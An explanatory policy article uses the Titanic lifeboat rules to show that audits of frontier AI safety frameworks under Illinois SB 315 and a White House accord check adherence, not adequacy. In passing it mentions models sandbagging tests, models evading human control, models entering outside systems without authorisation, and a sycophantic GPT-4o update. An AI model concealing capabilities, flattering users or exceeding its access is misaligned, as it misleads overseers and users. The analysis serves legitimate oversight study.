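# What an AI safety audit can show when the standard it checks may be inadequate

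## What is conformity assessment, and how can a standard be inadequate?

A safety audit compares a product, process or organisation with a standard, which is a set of written requirements from a law, a technical norm or a company's own policy. Even a careful and honest audit can pass something dangerous if the standard requires too little. The sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 is a well-documented case because a public inquiry examined both the lifeboat rule and the officials who applied it.

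The rule was a table that the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of merchant shipping, issued in March 1894. It set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its size. The number rose with tonnage until the last row, "10,000 and upwards". The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry explained in *Board of Trade's Administration* that every ship in that row needed at least 16 boats under davits (the cranes that lower them), with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. If those boats could not hold everyone, a large ship carrying emigrants had to add boats or rafts with another three-quarters of that capacity. That brought the Titanic's requirement to 9,625 cubic feet, enough for 962 people at 10 cubic feet each.

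The Titanic carried more than that. The inquiry's *Account of the Saving and Rescue of Those Who Survived* lists 14 lifeboats for 65 people each, two emergency boats for 40 each and four collapsible boats for 47 each, or 1,178 places in all. By the inquiry's count, 2,201 people were on board, and the ship could lawfully have carried 3,547. The owners had provided over 200 more places than the law required, but still over 1,000 too few for the people on board.

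The *Report of Survey* (1912), which the inquiry printed as an appendix, records the pass. It came from the Board of Trade's surveyors in Belfast and is dated 3 April. The Board's Marine Department stamped it as received on 15 April, the day the ship sank. The answer on the form to "Is the ship supplied with all the life-saving appliances required by the rules?" is "Yes", which was correct.

The rule does not explain all the deaths. Only 712 people survived, so hundreds of lifeboat places went unused. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry heard that many passengers refused to leave the ship, and that officers feared a full boat might buckle as it was lowered. But even if every boat had been full, nearly half the people on board would have had no place.

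### Checking against requirements

Engineers and regulators call this kind of checking conformity assessment. The usual reference for its terms is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". Conformity assessment therefore doesn't cover expectations that nobody has written down. In October 1912, for example, a speaker in the House of Commons pointed out that the lifeboat rules had never required a place for everyone on board (Hansard, 1912).

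Several activities come under the heading, and people often confuse them. The definitions below follow the ISO/IEC vocabulary; the lifeboat examples are invented.

| Activity | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure | Loading a lifeboat with weights to find out how much it can bear |
| Inspection | Examining a thing and deciding whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones | Counting the boats and looking over their oars and lamps |
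| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the requirements are met | Comparing a shipping line's drill records with the rules on drills |
| Certification | A statement by a third party that the requirements are met | An independent body issues a certificate for the ship |
| Accreditation | A statement by a third party that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent | A national body vouches for the body that certifies ships |

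Testing, inspection and audit produce evidence, while certification and accreditation are formal statements that rest on evidence. Under a note to the definition of an audit, somebody has to define the requirements before the audit begins, which matters a good deal for AI. The vocabulary uses the word "adequacy" in its definition of a review, but only for whether the assessor gathered adequate evidence, not for whether the requirements themselves are good enough.

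The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product checks it itself. A consultant acting on its behalf and under its control also counts as first-party. A second party has a user's interest in the product or represents people who do, and ISO/IEC includes regulators who protect consumers and the public in this group. The Board of Trade's surveyors were second-party assessors by that definition. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A third-party audit is an examination by such a body that ends in a report.

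An independent assessor makes a result more credible but does not change the requirements. According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), the quality of the information an assessment provides depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, the kinds of checks in the programme, and the "adequacy and appropriateness of the standards".

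Engineers use "verification" for checking whether the builders followed the specification, and "validation" for checking whether it was the right specification. In Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, verification answers "am I building the product right?" and validation answers "am I building the right product?" At NASA, verification means objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements document, and validation means showing that the product "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment". The surveyors' "Yes" was verification. Validation would have meant asking whether the boats would be enough if the ship sank in mid-ocean, and the form had no such question.

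(ISO/IEC gives the two words other meanings. There, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, and validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An AI auditor who offers "validation" in that sense may not be offering to judge the standard at all.)

### Frontier AI frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, sets the cutoff at models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Many frontier developers have published a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Companies use different titles for it, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".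 The frameworks typically cover chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. The companies write these frameworks themselves, and an Illinois law now brings in outside auditors to check whether developers follow them.

Many frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company must have those safeguards in place before it goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete rule of this kind would contain. The company first declares how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection, and shows by analysis why that protection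 keeps the remaining risk below the accepted level. If the company cannot reach the required protection, it stops development or deployment until it can.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has met every requirement of its standard. A standard is adequate if following it keeps that risk acceptably low. A developer adheres to a standard if it meets the standard's requirements. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the risks. A developer can break an adequate framework, or adhere fully to an inadequate one, much as the Titanic's owners met the 1894 lifeboat table.

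An invented rule makes the possible defects easier to see:

> Before releasing a model, the company will give it a 100-question multiple-choice exam in virology. If the model answers 80 or more questions correctly, the company will add appropriate safeguards against its use in making biological weapons.

Suppose a model scores 74 and the company releases it with no extra safeguards. An auditor checks the exam, confirms the score and reports that the company followed its rule. The report is accurate, but the release could still be dangerous for at least five reasons.

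### Five ways a standard can be inadequate

The rule may omit a hazard. This one covers only biological weapons, so a model that scores 74 could be very good at breaking into a power grid's control systems and the company could still release it. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that is meant to be electrically safe. A standard that covers only the cord, and not the heating element, does not meet that aim. The rules that applied to the Titanic had a similar gap, besides the shortage of boats. The inquiry found no legal requirement for boat drills, and no proper drill had taken place.

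Real frameworks have gaps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they give less attention to some risks, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. That may be a choice of scope, since the frameworks are about catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies commit to almost nothing that would help them discover dangers they have not already listed, which is harder to excuse as a choice of scope.

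A standard can also address the right hazard but require too little protection. A capability threshold does this when it is set too high. If models that score 70 can already give serious help to someone making a weapon, a threshold of 80 lets dangerous models through. Whether 80 is too high depends on how much risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, companies tend to describe the risk they will tolerate in words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. An outside critic can then say that a company has not justified its threshold, but will struggle to show that the threshold is wrong.

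The attempt to revise the lifeboat table met the same difficulty. In February 1911 the Board of Trade's principal ship surveyor, Mr Archer, drafted a far stricter scale that would have required a ship of the Titanic's size to carry at least 24,937 cubic feet of boats. That was enough for the 2,201 people on board in April 1912, but not for the 3,547 the ship could lawfully carry. Archer also wanted a discount for ships with efficient watertight compartments, on the view that a well-built ship would serve as its own lifeboat. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry calculated that, with the discount, the boats would have had room for only 1,750 people.

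The test itself may also fail to measure the hazard. A multiple-choice exam in virology mostly measures recall. Making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory work, and a model with a middling score might be excellent at working out why an experiment keeps failing. The score could mislead, too, if the model is "sandbagging", which Stelling and colleagues mention and which means concealing a dangerous capability during testing. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would not fix either problem, because the score would still be a poor measure of the hazard. The lifeboat table had a simple form of this defect. It was based on a ship's tonnage, but the need for lifeboats depends on how many people the ship carries. In July 1912 the inquiry's *Recommendations* dropped tonnage and based the requirement on the number of people the ship was meant to carry, with places for all of them except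 in special cases.

Some requirements are so vague that auditors can disagree about whether a company has met them. Suppose the next model scores 86, so the company has to add "appropriate safeguards", and it adds a line of text asking users not to make weapons. An auditor might well think the company has broken its rule. ISO/IEC allows inspectors to apply general requirements by professional judgement, so vague wording does not make checking impossible. But the auditor is then using their own opinion as the standard, and a second auditor with a different opinion could pass the same company. Carnahan and Phelps advise that standards should be precise and objectively verifiable. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the frameworks, even for decisions as large as pausing development. They grant that this may be a practical response to technical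 uncertainty. Even so, such wording leaves outsiders unable to determine whether a company has done what it promised.

Finally, a standard that was sound when written may be out of date because the technology has changed. Suppose the company wrote its exam when models could only answer questions in text. A later model with the same score of 74 can also search the web, run specialised software and order supplies, none of which the exam tests. This can happen even without new models, because people keep finding better ways to use the old ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that improved "scaffolding", the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can call for new safeguards even when the model's own abilities have not changed.

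This is the defect that the inquiry examined most closely in the lifeboat table. When the Board of Trade drew up the table in 1894, the largest emigrant steamer afloat was the Lucania, at 12,952 tons, and there seemed to be no need for rows above 10,000. The Titanic measured 46,328 tons. The table had not changed in 18 years, and Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, told the inquiry why. His reasons were not foolish ones:

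- The record of the Atlantic trade was clean, and he thought a government department had no business imposing rules on it while it stayed that way.
- Newer ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments.
- Sixteen boats and the supplementary ones were, in his experience, as many as a crew could handle quickly at sea, and further boats would need further crew who had no other work on board.
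- Agreed shipping routes and wireless telegraphy had made the crossing safer.
- Many owners were already carrying more boats than the table required.

Lord Mersey, who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in this explanation but rejected it as a justification for the delay. On the last reason, he argued that if owners were voluntarily exceeding the requirement, this was evidence that they knew it was insufficient. The Board had already begun to reconsider. After questions in Parliament, it asked three of its port officers for new scales in February 1911. All three proposed a large increase, and an advisory committee reported that July, but the old table was still in force when the Titanic sailed in April 1912.

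The lifeboat table shows that one rule can have several of these defects at once. It required too few places, it was based on tonnage instead of the number of people aboard, and it had not kept up with the size of ships.

### A failed standard and a failed audit

All five defects lie in the standard, so even a perfect auditor would not remove them. The audit itself fails when the auditor misses or hides a breach. Suppose the company's model scored 86, the company released it with no safeguards, and the auditor read only a summary that gave the score as 76. Even if the exam were excellent and the threshold exactly right, the audit would have passed a company that broke its own rule. Homewood and colleagues list inaccurate results among the risks of compliance reviews, along with the false sense of security that can follow.

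The two failures look alike to the public, because in both a company passes its audit and a disaster follows, but they need different fixes. An auditor who missed a breach may need more access, skill or independence from the company. An inadequate standard needs to be rewritten by somebody with the authority to do it.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry treated the complaints against the Board of Trade as two separate charges, that the Board had neglected to keep its rules up to date and that its officials had been careless in supervising the Titanic's plans and inspecting the work. The *Recommendations* also deal with them separately. One calls for lifeboat places for everyone on board, and another asks that the inspection of boats and life-saving appliances be "of a more searching character than hitherto". A more searching inspection of the Titanic would still have found that the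 number of lifeboats met the rules.

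## What do current laws and agreements ask AI auditors to check?

Two American documents from 2026 call for outside audits of frontier AI developers: an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, and a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under both, the auditor checks whether a company is doing what it set out to do. Neither requires the auditor to judge whether that is enough, although the Illinois law leaves slightly more room for such a judgement than some summaries suggest.

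### The Illinois audit

The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known by its bill number, SB 315. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each of them must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten things:

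1. Incorporating national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice.
2. Defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Applying mitigations (the act's word for safeguards) in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
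5. Using third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work.
6. Updating the framework.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out all of these processes.
10. Managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

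The list specifies which subjects a framework must cover, and the developer decides the content. For example, a company must describe how it defines its thresholds, but it chooses where to set them. Once the company publishes its framework, it has a legal duty to "comply with" it.

Every year the developer must hire a third party to audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the act. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, review it every year, publish a report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about risk. The protections for whistleblowers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents are in other sections, so the required audit doesn't cover them. Published summaries differ on the audit's scope. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence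 Safety Measures Act* (2026) is closest to the text, describing an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations". *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes a narrower check that the developer follows its own framework.

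Section 17 lets a developer comply with a suitable federal law instead, provided that law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". This wording is broader than Section 10's, perhaps because some legislators had a broader audit in mind. But it describes what a federal law must contain, and Section 10 still defines the Illinois auditor's job.

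In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Illinois General Assembly did not define the phrase, so a developer could presumably pass with some minor breaches. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements to the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance". The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has made senior people responsible and given them real power.

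The rules on independence are fairly strict. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the following year. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

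The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

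Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework, among other things, but not for having a weak framework. The audit happens once a year, whatever the company's release schedule, and a developer does not need a clean report to release a model. The only filing the act makes a condition of operating in Illinois is a disclosure statement with the company's owners, addresses and contacts.

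### Does anything in the act require adequacy?

The word "adequacy" appears once in Section 10, in the fourth topic. An auditor can check that the framework describes a review of the mitigations before release, and that the company held that review. If the company's reviewers judged the mitigations adequate on thin evidence, the company has still done what the act requires, unless its own framework set a stricter standard for the review. The fifth topic concerns outside experts who assess how well the mitigations work. Their assessment is close to a judgement of adequacy, but the auditor only has to check that the company used such experts as its framework describes.

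The invented company, again, gives each model a virology exam and adds safeguards if the model answers 80 questions correctly. Suppose it builds a full framework around this rule, covering all ten topics, and releases a model that scored 74. The auditor could object to some weaknesses. The act defines catastrophic risk to include help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. A framework that did not address cyberattacks would arguably not be the document that Section 10 calls for, and the auditor could report that. The auditor could also report that the company had skipped its annual review, which is some protection against an outdated rule. But Section 10 gives the auditor no standard for judging whether 80 is too high, or whether a written exam can detect the danger at all.

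The assessment of internal controls may be the best chance for an auditor who thinks the standard is worthless to say so. The act does not define "internal controls", and nothing forbids the auditor from offering a wider opinion. But DLA Piper reads this part of the act as covering how the company implements its framework, so the natural subject is whether the company has the people and procedures to carry out its rule, however poor the rule is. The auditor is also entitled only to the access that the audit duties reasonably require, so a company could refuse to hand over the experimental data needed to work out where the threshold should be.

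The developer can also change the framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. If the invented company expected its next model to score 86, it could raise the threshold to 90 before testing, publish its reasons, and release the model with no added safeguards. The auditor would check that the company published the new version and the justification on time. A company that discovers its exam is useless should be able to replace it quickly. But the same procedure applies whether a change strengthens or weakens the framework, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

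Elsewhere in the act, the Illinois General Assembly recognised that a company can be dangerous without breaking the rules. The act protects safety employees from retaliation if they report either a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who believed the framework was far too weak could therefore tell the Attorney General so, even if the auditor had found full compliance. From 2029, the emergency management agency will also report to legislators each year and can recommend updates to the act.

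### Could a weak framework count as a misleading statement?

Section 10 bans a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or about how the developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Honest statements are exempt if the developer had reasonable grounds for them at the time. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no court has interpreted these rules.

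How far the ban reaches probably depends on how much the company claims. If the virology framework describes the exam, the threshold and the safeguards, and the company follows it, there may be no false statement to punish. If the company also claims that the exam "reliably identifies any model that could help someone make a biological weapon," and its own scientists have written a memo explaining that it doesn't, that claim looks like a violation. If the scientists sincerely and reasonably believed in the exam, the good-faith exception would probably protect the company, even if the exam later turned out to be useless.

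The ban therefore applies to a developer that knows its framework is weak and presents it as strong, but not to one that makes an honest mistake. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete any claim that the safeguards are sufficient. Because the ban is part of Section 10, the audit covers it too. An auditor who came across the scientists' memo would have to consider whether the published sentence was a material deviation, which is the closest the Illinois audit comes to checking the framework's quality.

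### California and New York

Illinois took most of Section 10 from California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the same ten topics, the same 30-day rule for modifications and the same ban on misleading statements, but no audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the final votes. It said the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

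An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to the committee, legislators dropped that requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) notes that a developer that breaks its own framework can still face a penalty in California. However, the law does not require outside auditors to check for breaches.

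New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also once included an audit requirement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says it was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. Older summaries of the act may still list it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
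| Who writes the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both California and New York had considered a stronger duty. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required annual audits of compliance. An auditor checking that rule would have had to look beyond the company's own policy, because the bill limited the risk itself. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. An earlier committee analysis of *SB 53*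 quotes his veto message, which argued that any framework for regulating AI must "keep pace with the technology itself".

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, likewise barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was also dropped during the negotiations. DLA Piper describes the three enacted state laws as focused on transparency and reporting, with no substantive restrictions on developing or deploying models. Auditors would have struggled to apply the older wording consistently because "unreasonable risk" is vague. But any disagreement between them would have been about whether the model was safe to release, a question the Illinois auditor does not have to answer.

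### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. It has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that creates no new regulatory requirements. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other".

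Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the wording of the first three. First, the company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

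The accord asks the auditor to check whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a monitoring system to catch one in ten of its models' attempts to break into other computers, and the system catches one in ten, it is operating as intended. The first layer is more demanding, since it calls for controls that are "robust" and that keep models from hacking at all. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing. Another break-in would be good evidence that a company's controls were not robust, but the accord does not ask the auditor to assess robustness.

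The accord requires less public disclosure than the Illinois act. An Illinois auditor compares the company's conduct with a published framework, and the public gets at least a redacted report. None of the accord's four layers requires publication of the controls or the auditor's findings, and the findings go to a committee of the company's board.

On 3 December 2026 officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and it will "aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance with the accord.

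The companies will probably write these minimum standards themselves, though this is not entirely clear. Scribner and colleagues report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the accord's principles. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company may write its own, in which case there could be six different minimums. The published commitments don't assign any government body to approve them.

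The dates are also in an odd order, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, while under ISO/IEC's definition, an audit needs requirements that already exist. This does no harm if the auditors wait. An auditor that used the month to help draft the standards might improve them, but would then be checking its own advice. There is no deadline for the audits themselves, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The quoted phrase comes from the White House statement and might mean more than the accord does, since monitoring model safety could involve testing the models, while the accord's check that controls operate as intended need not.

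### Are the audits premature?

Industry opponents of the Illinois audit requirement mainly objected that it came too early. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, all technology trade groups, argued that there were no certified auditors, no established methods and no agreed safety standards to audit against. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill anyway.

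The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the objection weak, partly because the auditor checks only whether a developer follows its published framework and does not evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. This reply seems right about the missing safety standards, because an auditor can compare a score of 86 with a threshold of 80 and look for the promised safeguards even if experts disagree about what the threshold should be. But the reply works only because the audit leaves that question out, so anyone who gives this reply cannot also present a pass as evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.

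The reply is less convincing about methods. Some frameworks are vaguely worded, and the NYU centre itself quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. The Illinois auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have long had such standards for company finances, but it is much less settled how an auditor should decide, for example, how many of a frontier developer's safety tests to repeat. Brundage and colleagues, who favour these audits, warn that the audits could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in the industry without high standards for auditing.

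*Independent Evaluations*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reaches a similar view about AI audits in general. It concludes that they will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor, and that where consensus standards are missing, an evaluator may have to weigh many factors instead. One commenter thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make audits more consistent, but it would also discourage auditors from volunteering doubts about the framework.

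The NYU centre also replies that developers, auditors and officials have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty gives people a reason to train as auditors and work out methods. The state's emergency management agency could help by issuing non-binding guidance on what a proper audit involves, and a federal discussion draft would go further by having the government license the auditors. Signatories to the White House accord have only until the end of December 2026 to hire their auditors, a year before the Illinois duty begins.

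## Can a passed audit show that the standard is sufficient?

Suppose that in 2028 an auditor reports that the invented company has complied fully with its framework, including the virology exam. Anyone who concludes from this that the company's latest model is safe to release relies on five premises, each of which could be false.

| Premise | In the virology example | What an adherence audit contributes |
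|---|---|---|
| The auditor was right | The auditor saw the real exam score and understood it | Depends on the auditor's access, skill and independence |
| The developer adhered | The company gave this model the exam and acted on the score | Direct evidence, since this is what the auditor checks |
| The standard covers the hazard | Biological weapons are the only serious danger the model poses | Nothing direct |
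| The tests detect the hazard | Any model that could help a weapon-maker scores 80 or more | Nothing direct |
| The safeguards work | The "appropriate safeguards" stop people from getting that help | Evidence that the safeguards exist, but not that they are strong enough |

How far to trust the auditor depends partly on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, which may make them lenient, although firms that depend on their reputation also have a reason to be strict. Employees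 may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or breaching a confidentiality agreement.

Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". The Illinois act requires an audit only once a year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

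The other three premises need different kinds of evidence. To check coverage, somebody has to look for dangers that the framework doesn't list. To check the exam, they could give it to models already known to be good at the relevant laboratory work and see whether those models score above 80. To check the safeguards, they could try to get past them.

Developers have promised outside reviews of different parts of their safety work. Stelling and colleagues found in late 2025 that Anthropic limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI promised outside stress-testing of its safeguards, but no outside audit of whether it followed its framework. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual compliance audits and said it would seek expert advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. All three could truthfully say that outsiders review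 their safety work, but the reviews would support different claims.

Good test results can be irrelevant to a problem that the tests don't cover. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its evaluations had "generally looked good" and that the few users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. But none of its deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. An auditor could have confirmed every test result without learning anything about the sycophancy.

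### How much does a pass lower the risk?

Suppose a company plans 1,000 releases, of which 100 are dangerous. The standard covers the danger in 50 of those 100, and the company's checks catch 90% of those 50. In this simplified example, the company holds back every release that fails its checks, so it stops 45 dangerous releases and lets 55 through. It also wrongly stops 5% of the 900 safe releases and lets 855 through. In total, 910 releases pass, and 55 of them (6.0%) are dangerous.

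The same calculation works for any numbers:

> Chance that a passed release is dangerous = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

- p is the share of all planned releases that are dangerous (10% in the example).
- c is the share of dangers that the standard covers (50%).
- d is the share of covered dangers that the company catches (90%).
- f is the share of safe releases that the company wrongly stops (5%).

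The top line of the fraction counts dangerous releases that pass, and the bottom line counts all releases that pass. A pass is worth something here, because it lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 6.0%. Improving detection and improving coverage then have very different effects:

| | Coverage (c) | Detection (d) | Passed releases that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 6.0% |
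| Perfect detection | 50% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Wider coverage | 90% | 90% | 2.2% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows what share of planned frontier releases is dangerous, and c is especially hard to estimate because it depends on dangers people may not have thought of. The formula also treats each release as either safe or dangerous, though danger is a matter of degree. But with coverage at 50%, no number of extra auditors checking adherence to the same standard could bring the figure below 5.5%.

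An adherence audit can't even ensure perfect detection, because d depends on the tests as well as on the company's conduct. Suppose the tests detect 95% of covered dangers and the company acts on 95% of what they detect, which makes d about 90%. An auditor who got the company to act on every result would raise d to 95%, and the share of passed releases that are dangerous would fall from 6.0% to 5.8%. The audit would do more good at a careless company that had been acting on only half of its test results, where the share would fall from 8.2% to 5.8%.

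A pass is reassuring only if the standard stops a larger share of dangerous releases than of safe ones. In the example, it stops 45% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A standard that stopped 45% of both would be strict, but a release that passed would be as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random.

### Can a clean safety record fill the gap?

A standard isn't necessarily good enough just because many releases have passed and no disaster has followed. Sir Alfred Chalmers defended the old lifeboat table partly by pointing to the Atlantic trade's clean record.

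Suppose each release independently has the same chance, q, of causing a disaster. The chance of n releases without a disaster is then (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three" and use about 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. Twenty clean releases are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of up to about 15%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 clean releases.

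Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published frameworks in May 2025. If each made ten releases a year, together they would take 25 years to make 3,000 releases. Even then, a rate of one disaster per 1,000 releases would mean a disaster about every eight years, which many people would not call safe.

Dangerous releases do not always cause disasters, so a record with no disasters can include quite a few of them. In the worked example, 6.0% of passed releases are dangerous. If every one of those caused a disaster, a run of 20 passed releases would still have no disasters 29% of the time. If only one in ten did, that figure would be 89%.

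Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers took over critical tasks in aircraft and industrial plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should put the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing at t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Aviation requirements at the time included fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although that figure formally excluded software faults. To have even odds of another billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

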